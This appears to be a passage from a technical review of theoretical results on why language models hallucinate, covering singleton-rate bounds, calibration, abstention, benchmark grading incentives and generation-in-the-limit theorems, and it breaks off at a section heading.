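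References to research articles are also arbitrary, since no rule determines which titles exist. But authors and publishers want people to find their articles. Even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' web pages and in several publication indexes. Apart from very recent articles, most references should therefore occur many times in a large training set, and the missing mass for references should be small. If so, there is no statistical reason for a model to make up article titles.

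Models did make up references, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases. Their paper suggests limited capacity as one possible cause, because a model's parameters must store many kinds of information besides article titles. Better pretraining could then reduce the errors, as could letting the model look up facts in a database as it writes, even if the database contained only the training data. Such a database would not help with facts missing from the training data, such as what someone ate for lunch when nobody reported it.

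Their argument about references is plausible, but they guessed how often references appear instead of counting. The argument also requires each reference to appear more than two or three times. In the preprint's abstract, Kalai and Vempala wrote that there is no statistical reason to hallucinate on facts that tend to appear more than once. The published version replaced "more than once" with "repeatedly", which is more accurate. If every fact of some type has a frequency of 2/n, each appears twice on average, but about 13.5% of them never appear in the training data. At a frequency of 10/n, only 0.0045% never appear.

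Many arbitrary facts appear in text so often that the theorem does not force errors about them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*, which came out in 1977. A model cannot derive this date from a rule, but so many pages state it that a large training set is almost certain to include it.

A single training set can contain both lunch reports and references, so Kalai and Vempala extend their bound to several types of fact at once. Each type has its own singleton rate and miscalibration, both measured relative to all n documents. If lunch reports make up 1% of the training data and half of them describe a lunch that appears only once, the singleton rate for lunches is 0.005. If lunch reports also make up 1% of the model's output, a hallucination rate of 0.005 means that half of those reports are false.

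The error terms matter more for such a small category. With ten types of fact, a million documents and 99% confidence, the sampling term is 0.0072, which exceeds the singleton rate and makes the bound uninformative. With a billion documents, the term falls to 0.0002. The training set as a whole can have a low singleton rate even if the lower bound for facts about lunches is high, so an overall average could hide the difference between types.

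### Calibration in real models

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that the result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable." The theorem allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less. They consider this consistent with post-training, the training after pretraining that shapes how a model answers. They say post-training reduces hallucinations but makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

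The better calibrated a base model is, the more strongly the bound applies to it. In 2023, OpenAI published a chart comparing GPT-4's confidence in its answers to a multiple-choice test with its accuracy. The two agreed closely after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala reprint the chart but caution that it doesn't measure their kind of calibration.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues came closer by testing calibration over meanings. They sampled several answers to each question from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and used another language model to group answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, its most common answer is correct on 70% of the questions where its confidence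 is 70%. Base models were well calibrated on four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were less reliably calibrated, as were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues also propose an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could lower its log-loss by giving its most probable answer less probability in those cases. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They prove parts of this argument and conjecture the rest.

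These results make it more plausible that base models are calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but they don't establish it. Nakkiran and colleagues compare a model's confidence with its accuracy on questions, while the theorem concerns how closely the probability that a model generates a statement unprompted matches that statement's frequency in text. For a statement about a single lunch, that frequency may be below one in a million. Kalai and Vempala concede that their measure of miscalibration may be intractable to compute for many models, and recommend testing the theory on artificial data in which every fact has one standard wording.

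The bound also doesn't cover errors about a document given to the model, as in summarization or translation. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such errors, because a program that can check each statement against the source can filter out the unsupported ones.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that, for facts without a source to check against, a model could learn to distinguish arbitrary statements from systematic ones. People know that they may write an inequality such as 17 < 124,398 even if nobody has written it before, but that they may not make up a book title. Kalai and Vempala think language models might be able to represent this distinction too, since several studies have found that models can often detect their own hallucinations. A model with this ability can still hallucinate, because pretraining rewards it for predicting text accurately, and accurate predictions include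 statements about lunches that it has never read about.

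## Kalai and co-authors: questions, abstention and the singleton rate

People mostly use language models by asking questions, and a model can reply "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem covers neither questions nor abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues add both and show nearly the same bound, that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a 600-billion-parameter language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew the answer. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

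*Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the main theorems but renumbers them, and adds an experiment on how tests reward guessing.

### From writing answers to judging them

The proof compares writing statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones. Let V be the set of valid statements, including "I don't know", and E the set of plausible errors. The training distribution contains no errors. A classification test takes half its statements from the training distribution and picks the other half uniformly at random from E.

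Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The model accepts a statement as valid if this probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that for every model

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The last term, δ, is miscalibration at a single threshold:

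δ = |probability that the model generates a statement it accepts − probability that the training distribution produces one|.

The proof deals separately with the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts an invalid statement, it generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, while the test picks it with probability 1/(2|E|). Wrongly accepted statements therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

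The other failures are valid statements that the model rejects. Suppose they have total probability q in the training distribution, so they make up q/2 of the test. The model must then generate rejected statements with total probability at least q − δ, by the definition of δ. At most |V| of these statements are valid, and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this output and the rest is errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

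The earlier example of 1,000 equally common birthdays shows how close the bound can be. Suppose the training data cover 632 people, and the model generates each of their birthdays with a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 36.8% of its output evenly over all 365 dates for the other 368 people, so each guess has a probability of 1/365,000. There are 364,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The memorized birthdays are above the threshold, and every guess is below it, even if the guess is correct.

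The model therefore rejects the 368 true birthdays it never saw, which make up 18.4% of the test. Its output matches the training distribution at the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is twice 18.4% minus 1/364, which is 36.5%. The model's actual error rate is 36.7%.

Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to questions by giving each question c its own set of valid responses V_c and set of errors E_c, and using the probability of a response given the question. The bound keeps the same form, except that the fraction becomes the largest |V_c| divided by the smallest |E_c|. The bound is informative when questions have many wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the fraction is at least 1 and the bound is useless.

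### Errors that a better model can avoid

The same reduction covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. For multiple-choice questions with C options, one correct answer and no abstention, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without the calibration term:

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × lowest misclassification rate of any model of that type.

Kalai and co-authors apply their lower bound to trigram models. One prompt is "She lost it and was completely out of", with the choices "her mind" and "his mind". The other is identical except that it begins with "He". A trigram model uses only the last two words, "out of", in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time when the two prompts are equally common. This limit does not apply to a model that uses the whole sentence.

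Counting letters is a modern case. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Letters are hard for language models to count because the models process text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". Spelling out the word avoids this problem.

Other errors come from a lack of computing power. For example, no efficient program without the key can do better than chance at decrypting a securely encrypted message. The answer follows from a rule, but the model has no practical way to find it. Kalai and colleagues also list errors copied from the training text and errors on prompts unlike anything in it. None of these causes depends on the singleton rate.

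### The bound for arbitrary facts

For arbitrary facts, the training data alone determine the misclassification rate on unseen questions. Kalai and colleagues assume, as in the simple error floor, that the correct answer to each question is random and independent of the other answers. Each of the N training examples pairs a question c with a response, which is the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" otherwise.

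A singleton is now a question that appears with its answer exactly once. It may also appear any number of times with "I don't know". The singleton rate divides the number of singletons by all N examples, including the abstentions. Theorem 2 of the preprint (Theorem 3 in *Nature*) states that for any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

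The 2 in the second term counts the valid responses to a question, namely the correct answer and "I don't know".

The proof again treats the correct answers to unseen questions as if they were chosen after training. If such a question has k possible answers, rejecting a particular answer is a mistake only when that answer is correct, which has probability 1/k. Accepting it is a mistake with probability (k−1)/k. But the test gives a correct answer k−1 times the weight of each wrong one, so accepting and rejecting have the same expected weighted error. Whatever the model does, it gets half of this part of the test wrong on average.

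The misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass, which here means the probability that the next example answers a question left unanswered in the training data. Doubling this lower bound gives the missing mass, which the Good–Turing method estimates by the singleton rate.

Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model (δ = 0) and, with a probability of at least 99%, satisfies

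error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

This model memorizes every answer in the training data. On other questions, it abstains at the same rate as in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. As in the 2024 theorem, the singletons themselves need not cause any errors.

### Twenty percent of birthdays

Suppose the training data consist of birthday questions with a singleton rate of 0.20. Each question has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The sampling term depends on the number of examples:

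| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower bound before subtracting δ | Upper bound for the calibrated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

With a hundred million examples, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong on about 18% of questions. If δ is 0.05, the minimum drops to 13%. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative even at δ = 0.

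The lower bound of 0.077 for a million examples is valid but is a poor prediction of the error rate. It is low mostly because of rounding in the proof. Kalai and colleagues replace several smaller expressions with one simple formula, 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the permitted probability of failure. Keeping the smaller expressions shrinks the sampling term from 0.118 to 0.027 and raises the lower bound to about 0.167.

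The last term, δ, determines how much abstention lowers the bound. Suppose every birthday question in the training text comes with an answer, and a model responds "I don't know" to the 20% of birthday questions it has no information about. The model makes no errors, but it abstains on 20% of the questions while the training text never abstains, so its δ is 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate.

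A model can have a large δ and still make many errors. If it answers 1 January to every unseen birthday question, its δ is also about 0.20 and the bound again falls to about zero, but it gets nearly all of these questions wrong. The simple floor for learners that must answer, which doesn't require calibration, still applies to this model.

Adding abstentions to the training text does not eliminate these errors. The theorem assumes that the abstention rate for a question does not depend on whether its answer is in the training data. This is realistic, since people write "I don't know" when they lack a fact, not when a future model will lack it. A calibrated model reproduces the frequency of such replies but still guesses at many of the facts it has never seen. Abstentions lower the bound somewhat, because they count towards N and are never singletons.

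### Why pretraining pushes δ towards zero

This form of calibration is weaker than the one in the 2024 theorem, which compared probabilities at every level. It requires only that the totals above and below one threshold match. An auditor can estimate δ by sampling the training text and the model's output, then comparing the share of each sample above the threshold.

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, also called log-loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over text x from the training distribution, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for x. Kalai and colleagues consider what happens if we multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor s and then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the rate at which the loss changes is

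probability above the threshold in the model − probability above the threshold in the training distribution.

The size of this difference is δ. If it is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. The conclusion holds only if the model is flexible enough to make such a change and training finds it.

The pressure is weak when δ is small. Suppose 70% of the model's output is above the threshold, compared with 60% of the training distribution. The best rescaling would save 0.033 bits per statement. If the model's share is 61%, the saving is only 0.0003 bits. Pretraining therefore puts strong pressure on large departures from calibration but little on the last percentage point.

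The argument also concerns the loss on the whole training distribution, while training uses only a finite sample. After many passes over the same text, a model can keep lowering its loss on that text by giving nearly all its probability to statements it has memorized. In the extreme case, it never generates anything new, and its δ equals the missing mass. The derivation fits better when training makes a single pass or stops once the loss on fresh text no longer improves.

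### Evidence on calibration

The 2023 chart shows that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining. This result is more directly relevant to this theorem than to the 2024 one. If options to which the model assigns a probability of 30% are correct 30% of the time, and the same holds at every other level, then δ is zero at any threshold. But the chart covers only one old model, and its questions have four options, far fewer than the 365 in a birthday question.

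Nakkiran and colleagues extend the evidence to open-ended answers. In their experiments, base models were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. The researchers acknowledge testing only one kind of calibration, which depends on the most common of several sampled answers.

That measure provides little information about unseen arbitrary facts, which matter most here. A base model with no information about someone's birthday might give its favorite date a probability of 1% or 2%. A handful of sampled answers cannot show whether such a probability is accurate, and checking only the most common answer leaves out most of the answers above the 1/364 threshold. The experiments support the calibration premise for questions a model knows something about, but for unseen arbitrary facts the premise still rests mainly on the cross-entropy argument.

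Calibration scores for finished products measure something different, namely how well the confidence a model reports matches its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, includes such a score. Kalai and colleagues note that most models had calibration errors above 70% on it in 2025. They do not regard this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that always gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

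### Why only base models must err

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", does well-formed calculations, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it can't do most of what people want from a language model.

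The theorem is compatible with this program because the program abstains far more often than people do in ordinary text, which gives it a large δ. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues write that models should likewise be poorly calibrated in this sense after post-training. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure, and is right at least 90% of the time, judges its own knowledge well, but it counts as miscalibrated here because it doesn't imitate how often people write "I don't know".

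### How grading rewards guessing

If models can escape the bound by abstaining, post-training could teach them to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach abstention, because most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Search does not change this, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

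Kalai and co-authors examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade conversations on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors may get 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can still score higher than "I don't know".

Guessing earns very little on a question with many possible answers. A model that knows 80% of the birthdays in a test scores 0.8000 if it abstains on the rest and 0.8005 if it guesses. Such grading has a larger effect by not deducting points for wrong answers. If it deducted one point for each, the guessing model would score only 0.60.

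Kalai and colleagues propose penalties that depend on a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. The expected score for an answer is then

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below. For t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. (The preprint misprints the second as 2.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average at the first threshold, but −0.6 at the second and −3 at the third.

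Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national school examinations have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, and doing so in the main benchmarks rather than in a new hallucination test. When the penalty is unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the scoring rule. Stating it lets one model do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains, which they call behavioral calibration. An auditor can test for this using only right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

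The *Nature* version tests the incentive with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and check whether the two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. This check reduced wrong answers for every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule was stated in the question, the check raised the score in every case. The table gives average scores without and with the check.

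| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns do not compare the same method. When the question stated that there was no penalty, the models responded to a disagreement by choosing the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, which unsurprisingly did not lower accuracy. The last column is better evidence because the check could lead to abstention there and still helped.

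Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The experiment shows that scoring rules can change which method looks better to a developer. Because it did not train any model, it does not show that using different scoring rules during development would produce models that hallucinate less.

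### Criticisms and replies

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that language models hallucinate because of their architecture, and that changing rewards and benchmarks may alter their surface behavior but cannot remove the cause. On this account, a model has access only to patterns in text, not to the world. Where the training data provide too little grounding, the model cannot detect this, so it continues the pattern instead of abstaining.

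Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining produces errors however the model is later graded. But their bound applies to any architecture, so it gives no reason to single out the current one. The disagreement is over whether a language model can learn to abstain on the right questions, and their SimpleQA results suggest that it can to some extent. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so the model had mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. Its judgment was still poor, because it had originally given more wrong answers (20.8%) than right ones (16.0%).

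A second objection is that such a model would not be useful. The software news site InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who noticed that a model like this would answer "I don't know" more than half the time and wrote, "Nobody would use something that did that." The figure is right for SimpleQA, but o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that almost never abstained, was hardly more useful. It was correct on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%. It ranks above GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini scores −0.56 and GPT-5-mini scores −0.05.

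How much abstention people would accept depends on what they are asking and how much an error would harm them. A benchmark could settle this with a stated confidence threshold, but Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state one, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. Someone who is unsure of a birthday might truthfully say that it is sometime in autumn, but a test that accepts only an exact date or an abstention gives no credit for that.

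## Bounds for models that need not be calibrated

Both theorems by Kalai and his co-authors subtract a term for miscalibration, and some badly calibrated models can avoid hallucinating. For example, a program that repeats random training documents is badly calibrated but never states anything false. Other badly calibrated models always hallucinate, such as a program that outputs the same made-up statement about someone's lunch every time. The two programs differ in how often they produce statements absent from the training data. Das and Srivastava call the probability of such a statement the innovation rate, and they show that a model's hallucination rate depends directly on it, whether or not the model is calibrated.

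### Calibration, innovation and hallucination

Das and Srivastava keep most of the assumptions of the 2024 theorem. The training data contain no falsehoods, at most K statements are true, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. From these they derive a chain of implications:

perfect calibration and some missing mass → innovation → hallucination, with high probability → innovation.

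The first link concerns a true statement that is missing from the training data. A calibrated model gives this statement a probability equal to the average frequency of all the statements it considers equally likely. That average is above zero because it includes the missing statement, so the model can produce that statement.

For the second link, let U be the set of unseen statements and |U| their number. At most K of them are true, and all are equally likely to be true, so each is true with probability at most K/|U|. Any unseen statement the model can produce is therefore false with probability at least 1−K/|U|. In the lunch example, 2 million of 2 trillion claims are true, so an unseen claim has about a one in a million chance of being true.

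The last step is that the hallucination rate cannot exceed the innovation rate. The training data contains no false statements, so any false statement a model produces is new and counts as an innovation.

### How much of the innovation is false

Das and Srivastava also prove that nearly all innovation is hallucination. For any δ between K/|U| and 1, with probability at least 1−δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

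Here g is the model's probability distribution over statements and H is the set of false statements. The hallucination rate is g(H), and the innovation rate is g(U). The probability δ that the bound fails accounts for uncertainty about which unseen statements are true, given the training data.

Suppose the innovation rate is 0.10, K/|U| is 10⁻⁴ and δ is 0.01. Then K/(δ|U|) is 0.01, so with 99% confidence the hallucination rate is at least 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099, which means at least 99% of the model's new statements are false.

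In the proof, true statements make up on average at most a fraction K/|U| of the model's innovation. By Markov's inequality, the fraction exceeds K/(δ|U|) with probability at most δ. A model can come close to this limit. If it spreads 10% of its probability evenly over 100 unseen statements, there is up to about a 1% chance that one of them is true, and in that case its hallucination rate is 0.099.

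The result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that could tell which unseen statements were true could innovate without hallucinating. Under Kalai and Vempala's relaxed version of the assumption, with its factor r, Das and Srivastava's bound has rK in place of K. With the same innovation rate and K/|U| as above, the lower bounds on the hallucination rate are:

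| Allowed variation | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 (equally likely) | 0.0999 | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| r = 10 | 0.099 | 0.09 | No bound |
| r = 100 | 0.09 | No bound | No bound |

A model that has learned a rule may assign probability 1 to some statements it has never seen. If the average unseen statement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, then r is 10,000 and the bound disappears at every confidence level.

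At the other extreme, Das and Srivastava prove a bound that holds with very high confidence. With probability at least 1−K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least g(U)/(K+1). If a model puts more than g(U)/(K+1) of its probability on a single unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false. If it puts less than that on each one, the unseen statements that are true, at most K of them, cannot account for all of g(U), and the rest falls on false statements. The bound is tiny in practice. In the lunch example, an innovation rate of 0.10 gives a minimum hallucination rate of 0.00000005.

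### Why the size of the training data drops out

Without the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the number of training documents, n. The n comes from comparing the model's output with the training distribution. Each seen statement that shares a probability with unseen ones could take up to K/|U| from them in expectation, and there may be as many as n seen statements. Das and Srivastava avoid the comparison by starting from the innovation rate, which depends only on the model's output and the list of statements it was trained on. In the example, their bound is 99% of the innovation rate for any n.

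Das and Srivastava conclude that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. This is correct for a given innovation rate, but a model trained on more data may innovate less, and the theorem sets no minimum innovation rate. To derive a minimum from the missing mass, they must assume calibration again, and the conversion introduces the factor of K+1 that makes their version of the 2024 bound so weak. Without calibration, a model therefore avoids the lower bound on hallucination only if it makes fewer new statements.

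A developer with access to the training data can estimate the innovation rate directly by generating statements and counting the new ones. Das and Srivastava did this for n-gram models, which include trigram models. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews, labeled about 900 generated texts by hand, and also used four language models to judge the output. The judged hallucination rates closely followed the innovation rates. However, the judges decided whether a text was a review, not whether its claims were true, so the test mainly shows that new n-gram text is often gibberish.

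Exact matching also counts a paraphrase of a training sentence as new. In a second version, Das and Srivastava used a language model to compare meanings, and counted a text as new only if its similarity to every training text was below 0.95. The results were much the same.

### Generating new statements without errors

If unseen statements are not all equally likely to be true, a learner may be able to produce new statements without hallucinating. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. An adversary secretly picks one set from a known list of candidate sets, each of them infinite. The strings in that set are the true ones, and the adversary reveals them one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must output a string it has not seen, and nobody tells it whether that string is true.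 The algorithm succeeds if it stops making errors after some finite number of steps.

For example, the candidates might be the set of all integers and, for each whole number s, the set of integers from −s upward. If the lowest number so far is −5, the algorithm cannot determine whether −6 belongs. It can still output a number higher than any it has seen, which is in every candidate set that contains the numbers seen so far. Naming the right set is much harder, because the adversary can reveal a lower number each time the algorithm settles on a lower limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use number sequences like these to explain E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that identifying the true set is impossible in general.

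Their main theorem is that generation succeeds for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes the algorithm, which keeps a chain of candidates that contain everything revealed so far, each a subset of the one before, and takes its output from a set late in the chain. From some point on, the true set is always in the chain and the algorithm draws from that set or a later one, so its output is true.

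The theorem guarantees that the number of errors is finite, but it doesn't bound that number or the time until the last error. It doesn't involve fact frequencies, since the adversary can save a common fact for last. For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that the algorithm can generate new true strings forever after a certain number of distinct examples, which depends only on the list.

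The theorem generally doesn't cover arbitrary facts. If there are infinitely many people with unrelated birthdays, there are uncountably many ways to assign dates to them, so no numbered list can contain them all. An adversary can make every guess wrong by choosing each person's birthday only after the algorithm has guessed, as long as it reveals that birthday before the algorithm has tried all 365 dates.

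### Hallucination against breadth

In the integer example, the safe algorithm never outputs −6, even if all integers are true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their general algorithm has the same weakness. It generates too broadly at first and makes errors, and later it may draw from an ever smaller part of the true set. They asked whether this trade-off was unavoidable.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that a generator usually cannot have both consistency and breadth. They assume that the examples are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every true string a positive probability and every false one zero. A generator is consistent if, as the data grow, the probability that it can output anything false or already seen goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen true string goes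 to one.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no algorithm in a broad class, which includes every model that generates text one token at a time, can have breadth without errors for a collection of sets that cannot be identified from true examples alone. The proof is by contradiction. If a generator's possible outputs eventually matched the unseen true strings exactly, an algorithm could test candidate sets against those outputs and identify the true set. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Charikar and Pabbaraju's *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) presents a collection for which no generator of any kind can have breadth without errors.

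Consistency is easy to achieve in this setting if breadth is not required. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for any countable collection, some algorithm has an error probability of at most Ce^(−cn) after n examples. The constants C and c depend on the distribution, so the frequencies of the true strings affect how fast an algorithm becomes consistent, but not whether it can achieve both consistency and breadth.

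These error probabilities do not measure how often a model hallucinates, because a generator counts as inconsistent if it gives any false string a nonzero probability, however small. Ordinary language models give at least a tiny probability to nearly every string, so by this definition they hallucinate no matter how rarely they produce a falsehood.

Examples of false strings remove the conflict. In the integer example, learning that −6 is false rules out the set of all integers. More generally, an algorithm can pick the first candidate on its list that fits all the true and false examples so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the right one eventually conflicts with some example, so the algorithm settles on the right one. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. But the argument again depends on a countable list. Telling a model that one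 stranger was not born on 3 May leaves 364 possible dates and gives no information about anyone else.

The same impossibility holds when breadth is relaxed to let a generator leave out a finite number of true strings, if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. But in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report a result by Kleinberg and Wei that, for any countable collection, an algorithm can cover half of the true set, in a precise sense of density, with only finitely many errors.

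Panigrahi and colleagues allow an algorithm to make errors forever but limit how often it makes them. An algorithm meets the limit β if the share of steps on which it makes an error is at most β in the long run. For every β above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection for which some algorithm meets the limit β and none meets a lower one. They also construct a collection for which an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. All these collections are uncountable, since for every countable collection some algorithm makes only finitely many errors.

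β is a share of steps in a game, so it is not comparable to a singleton rate. The adversary reveals each true string exactly once, and no string is more common than another. Nor does a low β mean that most of the different strings an algorithm outputs are true. An algorithm that repeats correct strings on 99 steps out of 100 and invents a new false one on the other has a β of 0.01, yet most of its distinct outputs may be false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study algorithms that may not repeat themselves, and find the same range of unavoidable error rates.

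### Errors on infinitely many questions

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument, based on computability. In their setup, every input has exactly one correct output, and a model hallucinates if it gives any other output on even one input. They number the language models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and number the inputs s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct output for s₀ to differ from h₀'s, the correct output for s₁ to differ from h₁'s, and so on. Every model on the list therefore hallucinates on at least one input.

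If the correct answer to each input sᵢ must instead differ from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. Model h₅, for example, is wrong on s₅ and every later input. The argument covers all models that run in polynomial time, a class that Xu and colleagues say includes all current models. More data or a different architecture cannot help, because the proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the trained models' answers.

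Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable for real language models used as general problem solvers. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, that no model is right in every possible world. It doesn't show that a particular model must hallucinate in our world. The theorem also covers models that often abstain, because the proof can construct a world that contradicts any answer a model gives outside its training data, but a model that never answers such questions never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply to models that can consult external knowledge, and they acknowledge that it offers little insight into probabilities.

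*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing information about how likely each question is. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have a very low error rate. If question i comes up with probability 2⁻ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly has an error rate of about one in a million.

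They prove that, whatever the correct answers are and for any fixed distribution of inputs, enough correct training examples make the error rate as low as one likes, with high probability. Their algorithm is a look-up table like Hutter's, except that it returns an empty string for a new input instead of guessing. Very long inputs have little total probability, and there are only finitely many shorter ones. With enough examples, the inputs in the table account for all but a negligible share of the shorter inputs' probability.

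The number of training examples needed can be enormous. If inputs are written in a 27-character alphabet and at most 1% of them are longer than ten characters, the formula in their proof requires about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples to guarantee an error rate below 2% with 98% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues show that a requirement of this kind is unavoidable without further assumptions. If the inputs are equally common and at least twice as numerous as the training examples, inputs absent from training account for at least half of the probability. With an unlimited choice of answers, any learner's expected error in the worst case is then at least one half, which is essentially the simple error floor. They stress that practical systems can do better by exploiting regularities in language, but arbitrary facts have no such regularities.

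Kalai and Vempala draw their training documents from the true distribution, and the hallucinations in their theorem arise because the sample is finite. Suzuki and colleagues set the theorem aside because they misread it as a result about training data whose distribution differs from that of the real world.

The reply to Xu and colleagues and the singleton bounds can both hold because the reply concerns unlimited data, while the bounds concern a training set of a given size. For any fixed distribution, the missing mass goes to zero as the number of examples grows, and the look-up table's error rate cannot exceed the missing mass. At any particular size, the singleton rate estimates the missing mass. With the power-law frequencies and constants that Hutter used, reducing the missing mass to 1% takes about 7,850 examples when a = 2, but about 6 × 10²² when a = 1.1. For a = 1.1, a training set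 of 15 trillion tokens would be about four billion times too small even if each token stated a separate fact.

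## Miao and Kearns: varying the singleton rate in controlled training

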